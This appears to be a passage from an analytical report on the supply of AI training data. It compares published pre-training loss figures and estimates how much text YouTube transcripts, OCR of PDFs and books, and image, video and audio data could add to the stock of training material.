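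The strongest statements on that side came in late 2026 and were backed by figures. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pre-training loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He called progress on prediction the main source of new capabilities and expected more. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits defined partly by loss, which makes sense only if loss is a good measure of a model's power. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in people believing that its models will keep improving.

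Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He released Anthropic's own loss figures and argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Anthropic's loss had also kept falling, although his case would have been easier to make if it had stopped. Neither Kaplan nor Pachocki published how much text was used to achieve the improvement.

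### Published text-prediction figures

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of training. 机器之心 read further values from the published charts, along with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their publicly available form, so the scores slightly favour Claude. The two companies' losses are on different scales, so only the trend within each company is meaningful.

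| Model | Year | Loss on the company's own test | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI, unreleased | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |
| Claude 1 | 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 0.295 | – |
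| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic, unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's loss barely moved for years and then dropped. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a paper for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss fell more steadily, by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which also scored 0.250. From then to the unreleased model of November it fell twice as fast, although comparing a released model with an unreleased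 one exaggerates the change.

Some of the drop in OpenAI's loss could come from how the company measured it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter loss per token without any change in the model. The tokenizer can't account for a fall in 2026 if OpenAI kept the newer one, and Mowshowitz doubts that the whole pattern is an artefact. The choice of test matters more for a forecast about text. A model can get better at predicting OpenAI's code by training on more code, so the figures may overstate progress on ordinary prose. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same test with the same tokenizer, so OpenAI isn't the only company to have gone well below GPT-4.5's loss.

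Pachocki attributes the faster progress of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI systems doing some of the research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar explanation from public information. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and the model it finished around March 2026 combined two years of research. The company could then use the compute it had acquired in the meantime. gw offers this only as a baseline for judging other explanations, but it fits the chip shortage described by You (2025). If it is right, the flat stretch before 2026 was not a sign that text had run out.

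### Why progress doesn't show that text is plentiful

Several jumps in capability in the table have almost nothing to do with better text prediction. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have practically the same pre-training loss, yet their capability scores rise from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet by more than ten points at the same loss. The difference comes from what happened after pre-training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan points out that pre-training loss doesn't depend on this stage.

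The same pattern holds across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pre-training loss was nearly flat for most of that period. The speed of improvement would therefore have been a misleading measure of the supply of text, because progress accelerated while pre-training was contributing little at OpenAI.

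Falling loss is better evidence because it reflects pre-training, but we can't tell from it how much text a developer used. In the loss formula from the first section, the penalty for limited data is B/D^β. A developer can shrink it by raising D, the number of tokens, or by lowering B, so that the model learns more from each token. With the constants given there, halving B has the same effect on loss as using 6.6 times as much text. Better architectures, cleaner data and the stronger weight decay that Kim and colleagues tested can all lower B, and text generated by other models can raise D without new human writing.

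According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress is now the main driver of growth in capabilities, so much so that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. If he is right, demand for text could grow more slowly than the forecast assumes, and the existing stock would last longer. The figures are evidence against the claim that pre-training has stopped yielding gains, which was how many people understood "peak data". They don't show whether the companies have used a tenth of the good text or nearly all of it.

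## Measuring how much text transcripts have added and could still add

Developers can get more text by transcribing speech. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, but the transcripts were a tiny part of that model's training data. Transcribing all of YouTube and every podcast would produce thousands of times as much text as OpenAI's transcripts, but after filtering it would probably add only a few percent to the stock of good text. Scanned books and documents could add more.

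### How OpenAI transcribed YouTube

Metz and colleagues (2024) report in *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for AI*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI had used up its supplies of reputable English text by late 2021. The company had already collected code from GitHub, records of chess moves and homework questions from the study site Quizlet. Employees discussed transcribing podcasts, audiobooks and YouTube videos, and researchers built a speech recognition program called Whisper to do it. A team that included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the text.

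The story relies on anonymous sources, and the Times was suing OpenAI for using Times articles. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the report, replying that it uses "numerous sources" of data. Victor's earlier article for The Information, *Why YouTube Could Give Google an Edge in AI*, provides some independent support. It reported that OpenAI had secretly trained some models on YouTube data, citing one person with direct knowledge.

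OpenAI had probably exhausted the kinds of source it then considered reputable, but not all good text. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) later extracted 15 trillion tokens of good web text from Common Crawl, and much of that text was already in the archive in 2021.

Google also transcribed YouTube videos for its models, according to five people who spoke to Metz and colleagues. Google said that its models "are trained on some YouTube content" under agreements with the people who post it, but did not say how much. Some Google employees reportedly knew what OpenAI was doing and didn't intervene, because a complaint might have drawn attention to Google's own use of transcripts. Google said it had no knowledge of OpenAI's practices. Because Google owns YouTube, it has the easiest access to the recordings and may have used far more of them than OpenAI did.

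### How Whisper works

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet. Whisper divides a recording into 30-second segments. An encoder turns the sound into vectors, and a decoder generates the transcript one token at a time from those vectors and the text so far. The decoder is in effect a small language model with audio as an extra input, which helps it transcribe unclear words but also means it can produce words that nobody said.

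Older speech recognition programs had produced many of the transcripts that the team found online. A model trained on these would learn their mistakes, so the team removed transcripts that showed signs of machine output, such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. After training a first version of the model, the team checked the sources on which it made the most errors and found more poor captions, along with transcripts that covered only part of the recording.

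The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in a correct transcript. On 25 English recordings that ranged from broadcasts to phone calls, professional human transcribers had a word error rate only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. With a program that accurate, a company could transcribe a million hours of speech without paying human transcribers.

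### Counting the tokens

People speak English at about 150 words a minute, so

150 words × 60 minutes ÷ 0.8 words per token ≈ 11,000 tokens per hour

A million hours therefore gives about 11 billion tokens. OpenAI has never disclosed the size of GPT-4's training set, but a common outside estimate is 13 trillion tokens. The 20-token rule gives 8 trillion for a run with GPT-4's compute. The transcripts come to 0.09% of 13 trillion tokens, or 0.14% of 8 trillion.

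If the transcripts were no better than average text, they would have lowered the model's loss too little to notice. By the loss formula from the first section, adding 11 billion tokens to 8 trillion lowers the loss by about 0.00002. OpenAI may have cared more about the kind of text than the amount, since Metz and colleagues describe the aim as getting new conversational text. The transcripts may also have looked like a larger addition at the time, since 11 billion tokens is nearly 4% of the roughly 300 billion on which OpenAI had trained GPT-3.

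Other projects have since worked with similar or larger amounts of speech. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, used Whisper to transcribe 1.1 million openly licensed YouTube videos for a public training set. *Common Corpus* (2025), which is also open, includes transcripts of about two million videos. For the model described in *MOSS-Speech* (2025), which listens and speaks, the developers gathered about 9 million hours of audio from the internet. They transcribed the podcasts but used the video soundtracks without transcribing them.

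The table converts these amounts into tokens at the same rate of speech. The last two rows are estimates of everything available, explained below.

| Collection | Hours of audio | Tokens if people speak throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile transcripts | 470,000 | 5 billion |
| OpenAI's YouTube transcripts | over 1 million | 11 billion |
| MOSS-Speech audio | 9 million | 100 billion |
| All indexed podcasts | 95 million | 1.1 trillion |
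| All of YouTube | 2.4 billion | 27 trillion |

The million hours OpenAI transcribed were about 0.04% of YouTube, so we can't infer much from the known cases about how much text speech could provide. The companies with the largest models haven't disclosed how much they have transcribed since.

### An upper bound for recorded speech

A frequently quoted figure is that users upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, which is 263 million hours a year, or 2.6 billion hours in ten years. At 11,000 tokens an hour, ten years of uploads would give about 30 trillion tokens if every video contained continuous speech.

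Multiplying the number of videos by their average length gives almost the same result. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 14 billion videos averaging 615 seconds, which makes 2.4 billion hours, or 27 trillion tokens at 150 words a minute. This total could also be too low, because some people talk faster, but even 180 words a minute would raise it by only a fifth.

Epoch AI also estimates that there are 500 billion to a trillion seconds of public audio, which would give only 1.6 to 3 trillion tokens. This estimate leaves out most video soundtracks, because Epoch AI was adding up what each kind of data could contribute and soundtracks overlap with the videos they belong to. Podcasts make up the largest part of the audio. One index lists 143 million episodes, which at about 40 minutes each come to some 340 billion seconds, or 1.1 trillion tokens. An estimate of how much text speech can provide should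 include the soundtracks, since most recorded public speech is in videos.

(Epoch AI gives a much lower number in one place. It takes 30 million podcasts of ten minutes each, at three tokens a second, and puts the result at 2.7 billion tokens. Those inputs actually multiply to 54 billion.)

Much of the running time on YouTube is music, game sound or silence. Some of the speech is already on the web as text, including many lectures, speeches and audiobooks, and people often upload the same recording more than once. The rest varies widely in quality. *MOSS-Speech* considers natural speech to have a low density of knowledge, and compensates by adding good written text read aloud by a speech synthesizer.

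Suppose that people are speaking during half of YouTube's running time and all of the podcasts', and that 10 to 40% of this speech is worth keeping after filtering, the range that Villalobos and colleagues assume for web text. That leaves roughly 1.5 to 6 trillion tokens. Both assumptions are guesses. The share worth keeping could easily be lower, because far more people record unplanned conversations than write them down.

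These tokens would add 1.5 to 6% to the roughly 100 trillion tokens of good web text. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, even a 6% increase would delay running out of text by less than a month. At the slower 1.4-fold growth of the disclosed training sets, the delay would be about two and a half months. Even if every second of YouTube were good, unduplicated speech, the delay would be about four months at the faster rate and a year at the slower one.

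The amount could still matter for a single training run. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so another 6 trillion from transcripts would be 18% more. By the loss formula, that would lower the loss by about 0.0014, assuming the transcripts are as good as the rest of the data. Private calls and meetings would add to the supply, and Epoch AI thinks private audio probably exceeds public audio. But the privacy objections to training on people's messages apply just as much to their conversations.

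### Text read from page images

Pictures of pages are another source of text that ordinary web scraping misses. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns them into text, much as Whisper does with sound. Newer OCR programs are vision-language models, which take in an image and write out what it contains. *Unlocking Trillions of Tokens in PDFs with Vision Language Models* presents one of these, olmOCR, which was made by further training an existing 7-billion-parameter model on nearly 260,000 pages. Most of the pages came from PDFs on the web, and about 18,000 came from scanned books.

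The largest well-documented collection is Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), which contains over 3 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Hugging Face built it from the PDFs in Common Crawl, after it had already worked through the ordinary web pages. PDFs make up only about 0.6% of that archive, but they tend to be long reports, manuals and papers. Common Crawl had cut off many of the larger files at one megabyte, so the team downloaded those again from the original sites if they were still available.

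Most of these 3 trillion tokens probably didn't come from images, however. Software can extract text directly from many PDFs, and only scanned pages need OCR. Running an OCR model on every file would have cost too much, so Hugging Face trained a small classifier to pick out the files that needed it. The classifier sent 369 million of the 1.29 billion files to OCR, and cheaper software extracted the text from the rest.

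Some of the text also overlaps with sources that other estimates of the stock already include, such as scientific papers and court documents. Filtering removed more than two-thirds of the original collection, but some of what remains is not obviously useful. For example, one of the most common sources in the English part is a website with hundreds of thousands of horse race records.

Three trillion tokens would add 3% to the stock of good web text, enough to meet about two weeks of growth in demand if demand grows 2.4-fold a year. Books could add much more. The world's distinct books contain about 21 trillion tokens by the Educating Silicon count described earlier, nearly all of it edited prose. The raw total is smaller than YouTube's, but far more of it should survive filtering. Kandpal and colleagues include scanned books published before 1929, whose copyright has expired in the United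 States.

Developers have already used many of the books that are easy to get. Meta's vice president of generative AI told colleagues that his team had used almost every English-language book available on the internet, according to recordings that an employee shared with Metz and colleagues. The gain from OCR depends on how many of the remaining books developers can scan or buy, and on how many scans companies already have.

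### Evidence that the extra text helps

Hugging Face tested PDF text directly by training models of 1.67 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens each, changing only the source of the data. The tests included general knowledge and table understanding. Models trained on PDFs alone did about as well as those trained on a strong mixture of filtered web text. Adding PDFs to that mixture gave better results than either alone, and also beat Nemotron-CC v2, a leading public dataset. The best result came from mixing web text with the 10% of the PDFs that a classifier rated most educational.

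Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so adding PDFs meant removing some web text. PDF tokens, at least in moderate amounts, were therefore at least as useful as the web tokens they replaced. The headline scores are average ranks across the tests, so they show which dataset was best but not by how much. The models were small, and the experiment doesn't separate scanned pages from PDFs that already contained machine-readable text.

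There is no comparable evidence for speech. A proper test would train two models on the same number of tokens, replacing some of the web text with transcripts in one of them. OpenAI has published no such comparison for GPT-4. Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate model on each of their larger sources to judge its quality, but their YouTube transcripts were probably too small to include. Each model trained on 28 billion tokens, and the team tested only sources that it could repeat fewer than four times, so a source needed more than 7 billion tokens. The transcripts had about 5 billion.

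Their complete dataset includes the transcripts, which make up about 0.3% of its text by the estimate above, but the transcripts' contribution can't be separated from that of the other text. A model trained on a filtered version did well on questions about science and academic subjects, and poorly on some tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the dataset has too little text like personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports. YouTube has plenty of videos on those subjects, so tests could start there, where transcripts might help more than their token count implies.

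### How transcripts go wrong

Whisper's accuracy depends heavily on the recording. In 2022, Radford and colleagues reported English word error rates of 2.7% for clearly read audiobooks, 4% for TED talks, 17.6% for one set of phone calls and 36.4% for meetings recorded with a distant microphone. The average for seven collections of longer English recordings was 10%, or about 900 errors in an hour of speech. In other languages, the error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in training audio, and most languages had less than 1,000 hours. The text-equivalent of YouTube's non-English videos is therefore less certain than that of its English ones.

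Besides misheard words, Whisper's transcripts sometimes contain errors that no human listener would make. Some leave out the first or last few words of a segment, repeat the same phrase over and over, or have nothing to do with the recording. Early versions also produced names for the speakers, almost always wrong ones, because many training transcripts included names that nobody could have worked out from the sound.

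OCR models fail in similar ways. The model that Hugging Face used sometimes repeated itself until it reached its limit of 8,192 tokens. On blank pages and pages with only graphics, it generated fluent paragraphs that weren't on the page. Given a page of decorative handwriting, for example, it wrote a short essay on how networks of connections represent modern society. Speech and OCR models probably fail for the same reason. They generate text that is likely given the audio or image, and they still do so when it contains little information.

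Invented text is harder to remove than ordinary OCR errors. Older programs tend to produce garbled words, which Kandpal and colleagues filter out by discarding documents whose words are too improbable, but fluent invented text passes this filter. Hugging Face found invented text on about 0.1% of pages. It caught these pages only because they all began the same way, so it could pick out candidates and have a second model check whether each page was really blank. Invented text without such a pattern could remain in the data unnoticed.

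Repetition is easier to catch, because repeated text compresses unusually well. Radford and colleagues compress each segment's transcript with a file-compression program. If the transcript shrinks by a factor of more than 2.4, or if Whisper gave its own words a low probability, Whisper transcribes the segment again with more randomness in its choice of words. This and several other fixes lowered the average error rate on long recordings from 11% to 10%. The compression check doesn't detect recordings that appear on YouTube several times, which developers have to find by comparing whole transcripts.

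A second transcript of the same recording offers another check. *Understanding Zero-shot Rare Word Recognition* describes a dataset of 190,000 hours, mostly from YouTube, built to improve speech recognition.

That 2025 paper compared Whisper's transcript of each segment with the video's own captions and dropped the segments where the two differed too much. This should remove most made-up text, since two programs are unlikely to produce the same false sentence. It probably also removes a good deal of real speech that is noisy, heavily accented or full of technical terms, since transcripts from different programs differ most when the recording is hard to understand.

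Transcript quality also depends on the transcription program. Many YouTube videos come with automatic captions, which cost a developer nothing to produce, but *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) rates Whisper's transcripts as higher in quality. Even an accurate transcript contains the false starts and loose sentences of ordinary speech. *MERLOT* (2021), which trained a model on YouTube videos, used a language model to rewrite the captions so that they read more like written English. The rewritten text is easier to read, but some of its words come from the language model rather than the speaker.

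## Converting images, audio and video into text-equivalent tokens

A transcript is text, so its tokens count like any others. Photographs and video frames often contain no words, so to compare them with text, a forecaster has to decide how many text tokens each image or second of video is worth. Multiplying that rate by the number of images or seconds gives a stock in text-equivalent tokens. Published rates range from 2 to about 1,000 tokens per image. At 3 tokens, the world's images and video come to about a tenth of the text on the indexed web, and at 1,000 they come to forty times that text.

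### Setting a rate for one image

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tried to work out how many words a picture is worth. They trained models to take in an image and predict its caption, then compared the loss on the caption when the model had the real image with the loss when it had a blank one. The real image lowered the total loss by about 8 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The best models had a loss of 2.6 nats per caption token, so

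8 nats ÷ 2.6 nats per token ≈ 3 text tokens

This method suits a forecast about language models because it counts only information that helps to predict words. But the result is best read as a minimum. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon, many of the captions had little to do with the picture, and larger models extracted more information. The method also ignored anything in the image that the caption left out. Epoch AI describes the 3 tokens as the information an image adds to its description, but Henighan's team measured the information the two share.

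Counting all the information in the image gives a much higher figure. The same team estimates that even a perfect model would have a loss of about 6,800 nats on a 32-by-32 image, equivalent to 2,600 text tokens. Most of that is presumably the exact shade of each pixel, which is of little use for predicting text. A tiny image can therefore count as 3 tokens or 2,600, depending on which information we think is useful.

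A simpler approach is to count the tokens that existing models use. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Chameleon turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens, while in June 2024 OpenAI charged for 255 tokens when GPT-4o processed an image of the same size. Because these counts come from working systems, they show how much detail developers were willing to pay for, but not how much a model learns from it. Most encoders divide an image into a fixed grid, so a clear sky gets as many tokens as a page of print. Yu, Weber and colleagues (2024) note in *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* that vision models can train with three-quarters of each image hidden and perform no worse, so much of the grid must be redundant.

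Villalobos and colleagues took 3 tokens as the low extreme and a few hundred as the high one, and used their geometric mean, about 30:

√(3 × 300) = 30

No experiment supports 30 in particular. It is a sensible midpoint between two guesses, being ten times the lower, which is a minimum, and a tenth of the higher, which is a design choice.

In its August 2024 study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI instead used 22 tokens, a rate that comes from TiTok, the tokenizer Yu's team built. TiTok feeds a network the patches of a 256-by-256 image along with 32 extra vectors, which collect information from all the patches. It then discards the patches, replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, and rebuilds the image from those 32 tokens. *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* (2025) explains that such tokens can capture features of the whole image because they have no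 fixed place in it. TiTok scored 2.21 on a standard measure of how far a set of rebuilt images differs from the originals, where lower is better. An established tokenizer that used 256 tokens scored 2.28.

Epoch AI then adjusted for the size of the codebook. A choice among 4,096 image tokens carries at most 12 bits, and a choice among some 65,000 text tokens carries at most 16, so

32 × 12/16 = 24 text tokens

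The published rate is 22 text tokens per image because Epoch AI assumed a codebook half as large. This makes almost no difference. A more serious problem is that the adjustment compares the most information each kind of token could carry, and text tokens carry far less than 16 bits because text is predictable. Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 nats is under 3 bits per token. If TiTok's tokens are close to unpredictable, the 384 bits in an image equal about 135 text tokens instead of 24.

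The tokenizer's results also depend on what was in the images. Yu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show one main object, and used at least 64 tokens for images of 512 by 512 pixels. Their score measures whether the rebuilt images look realistic as a group. Rebuilt street scenes could score well even if every sign were illegible, although the signs might be the most useful part for a language model.

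The table applies these rates to 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, counting each second as one image. For comparison, the indexed web has about 510 trillion tokens of text before filtering.

| Basis of the rate | Text tokens per image or second | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Information shared with a caption | 3 | 60 trillion |
| Efficient tokenizer, as adjusted by Epoch AI | 22 | 440 trillion |
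| Geometric mean | 30 | 600 trillion |
| A typical encoder | 300 | 6,000 trillion |
| Chameleon's encoder | 1,024 | 20,500 trillion |

All of these rates depend on a judgement that a certain amount of visual data is as good as a certain amount of text. Only training experiments can test that judgement, by measuring how much text the visual data can replace without raising the model's text loss.

### Counting the images, video and audio

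Nobody has a good count of the images on the web. Villalobos and colleagues start from the number of photographs that people take, which they put at a couple of trillion a year, and assume ten years at that pace. Their total of 300 trillion tokens fits one trillion photographs a year, since

1 trillion × 10 years × 30 tokens = 300 trillion tokens

and two trillion a year would give 600 trillion. Epoch AI also takes one trillion a year and arrives at about 10 trillion images. Both studies treat the result as an estimate of what is on the internet. Many photographs never leave the phone that took them or the owner's private storage, so the public stock could be much smaller.

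Epoch AI estimates that the whole internet has about 10 trillion seconds of video, rounding up from YouTube's 2.4 billion hours (8.6 trillion seconds). At 22 tokens per image and per second of video, 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video come to 440 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI reports as "roughly 400T".

Villalobos and colleagues have a much larger figure for video, 1,350 trillion tokens, but it doesn't follow from the method they describe. They start with ten years of YouTube uploads at 500 hours a minute, which is 9.5 trillion seconds. They say that they count each second as 30 tokens. They then divide by 0.07, because YouTube has 7% of internet traffic and they assume that it has the same share of the video. Anyone can repeat the calculation:

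9.5 trillion seconds × 30 tokens ÷ 0.07 ≈ 4,000 trillion tokens

This is three times the published figure. Using 10 tokens a second instead of 30 gives 1,350 trillion. The paper's figure for YouTube alone, 100 trillion tokens, also fits 10 tokens a second, whereas 30 would give 284 trillion. The team therefore seems to have calculated with 10 and written 30. They give no reason for using 10, but they do mention that almost all the useful information in a video might be in the speech, which they estimate can't exceed 4 or 5 tokens a second. If so, even 10 would be too high.

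Dividing by 0.07 makes the stock 14 times as large, so it has a bigger effect than the slip. Epoch AI draws the opposite conclusion from the same 7%, reasoning that this is so large a share of all traffic for one site that the internet probably doesn't have much more video than YouTube does. Neither argument is very good. The other 93% of traffic includes search engines such as Google and Baidu, which host little video, so dividing by YouTube's share surely overstates the total. But it also includes Facebook and Instagram, where people post a great deal of video, so counting only YouTube probably understates it.

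Treating a second of video as one image is also doubtful. Epoch AI notes that a high-resolution photograph takes up about 2 megabytes and an hour of high-definition video about 1 gigabyte, or 0.28 megabytes a second. Judging by file size, a second of video has about a seventh as much information as a photograph, because each frame is nearly the same as the one before. A seventh of 22 tokens is about 3, roughly what a transcript of continuous speech would provide. At that rate, 10 trillion seconds of video would be worth about 30 trillion tokens instead of 220 trillion.

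For audio, Epoch AI starts from the 500 billion to one trillion seconds of public recordings discussed in the previous section. Neural encoders can compress sound to less than 1,500 bits a second with good quality, and at 16 bits per text token this is

1,500 ÷ 16 ≈ 94 tokens a second

which gives 50 to 100 trillion tokens in total. Transcripts of the same recordings would have at most 3 trillion. The other tokens describe the voice, the background noise and the music, and it isn't clear how much of that would help a model with language. The rate is also inconsistent with the one for video. A second of sound alone counts as 94 tokens and a second of video as 22, so deleting the picture from a video would make it four times as valuable.

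### Why two studies reached opposite conclusions

Epoch AI published both studies in 2024, and their starting estimates of the amount of text are nearly the same. The table gives their estimates of data stocks in trillions of text-equivalent tokens, before adjusting for quality or repetition.

| | Villalobos and colleagues | Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 510 | 500 |
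| Images | 300 | 220 |
| Video | 1,350 | 220 |
| Audio | – | 50–100 |
| Total | 2,160 | about 1,000 |

The study with the larger estimate was the more pessimistic. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that there are not enough images and video to prevent a shortage of data, although by their own figures these would more than quadruple the stock. Epoch AI wrote that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the stock, but its figures imply only a doubling.

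Part of the explanation is that the studies asked different questions. Villalobos's team wanted to know when training sets would outgrow the supply. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, a stock 4.2 times as large only delays the shortage by about 20 months. At the slower 1.4-fold growth of the disclosed training sets, the delay would be a little over four years. The other study examined whether a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030. Such a run needs about 820 trillion tokens by the 20-token rule. The 500 trillion tokens of text aren't enough, but adding 440 trillion tokens of images and video brings the total to 940 trillion, which is enough.

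At the study's central estimate of 22 tokens per image or second of video, images and video would each add 220 trillion tokens to the 500 trillion tokens of text. Together they would make the stock 1.9 times as large and allow training runs with about 3.5 times the compute, because compute-optimal training compute grows with the square of the data. Epoch AI suggests that images and video "might each contribute as much as text", which would triple the stock and allow training runs about ten times as large. That would take 50 tokens per image and per second of video, which is above the central estimate but well within the study's range of 2 to 290.

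A larger stock of data also doesn't necessarily mean a better language model. Epoch AI says there is too little research to conclude firmly whether training on images and video improves a model's language. It expects companies to train on them partly because they want models that can use a web browser or hold a fluent conversation, and the data is useful for that whether or not it improves writing. Developers would also have to train on a larger share of images and video to use the whole stock. Chameleon's training data was 37% images and GPT-4's was reportedly 15%, but if images and video tripled the stock, they would make up two-thirds of it.

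Villalobos and colleagues note that cameras could record far more than they do, while people can't easily write ten times as much. Manufacturers produced 7 billion image sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would capture 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video, over a thousand times the team's estimate of the stock on the web. Much of that footage would show the inside of a pocket or an empty room, so the number of text-equivalent tokens assigned to each second would have to fall as the amount of footage grew.

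### From 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens

For the data available by 2030, Epoch AI gives an 80% interval of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, based on a simulation that draws each uncertain input from a range. The study illustrates how the high end could come about. It assumes 2 quadrillion tokens of text, 40 trillion images and seconds of video, and 100 tokens for each of them:

2 quadrillion + 40 trillion × 100 = 6 quadrillion tokens

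It then assumes that the stock doubles by 2030, that developers discard 80% of it, and that they train on the rest for ten epochs:

6 quadrillion × 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 24 quadrillion tokens

which the study rounds to about 20 quadrillion. Compared with the central estimates, visual data has grown ninefold in this example and text fourfold. The example also counts ten epochs as ten times the data. By the repetition formula that Muennighoff's team fitted to text, ten epochs are worth just under eight, which would lower the result to about 19 quadrillion.

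The low end, 400 trillion, is less than the study's central estimate for text alone. If an image is worth only 2 tokens, 20 trillion images and seconds of video add 40 trillion tokens, and the forecast depends almost entirely on text. The interval includes scenarios where visual data adds little and scenarios where there is twice as much visual data as text. The interval for training compute is much wider, from 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

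### The argument from a child's visual input

Some researchers think that tokenizer-based estimates miss how much there is to learn from seeing. The best-known argument comes from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he explained it in a 2024 interview, which appears in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A large language model, he said, trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, so

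16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has therefore taken in 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun concludes that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world, and that language contains too little information for a model to learn how the world works. According to *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), the 20 megabytes comes from assuming that each eye has a million nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second.

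The factor of 50 is unreliable. Two bytes can store a token's number, but the text itself takes about four. At that size, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes, and the child's input is only about nine times as large. In the later version of the comparison, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun estimates that all the text on the internet and the child's visual input are each about 10¹⁴ bytes. The indexed web, at 510 trillion tokens, has about 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes of text, more than the child's input in either version.

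Even a reliable ratio would compare only volume, which is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. In the interview, Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text may teach far more than a byte of visual data. LeCun replied that language only approximates what people perceive and imagine, and that tasks such as building something from wood depend on mental models that have little to do with words. His reply is a good reason to expect that text leaves things out, but it doesn't measure how much a byte of video can teach.

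LeCun accepts that video is redundant and, according to Le, considers this an advantage, because a model needs redundancy to learn by prediction. He is right that a model can't learn from pure noise, since no part of it helps to predict another. But redundancy also means that most of the data repeats what the model has already seen. In an hour of footage of a parked car, a model would learn almost nothing after the first few seconds, because nearly every frame is easy to predict.

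Even the parts of a video that aren't redundant may be useless to a model, because they can't be predicted. LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues had spent about ten years trying to train models to predict video. When a camera pans across a room, a model might guess that there will be a wall, but it can't know the texture of the carpet. He called the attempts to learn good visual representations by filling in missing pixels "a complete failure". He proposes a different kind of model that predicts an abstract description of the scene and ignores unpredictable details. He also dismissed the vision features of the language models of the time as hacks. His argument therefore supports building new kinds of models for video more than adding video tokens to a language model.

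A model can also learn from a small amount of visual experience. Scientific American reports that researchers trained a simple model to match words to images with 61 hours of video and sound recorded from a child's point of view, about 0.4% of the time that the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake. Matching words to objects is a modest skill, but the result suggests that the first hours of video may be worth much more than the thousands that follow.

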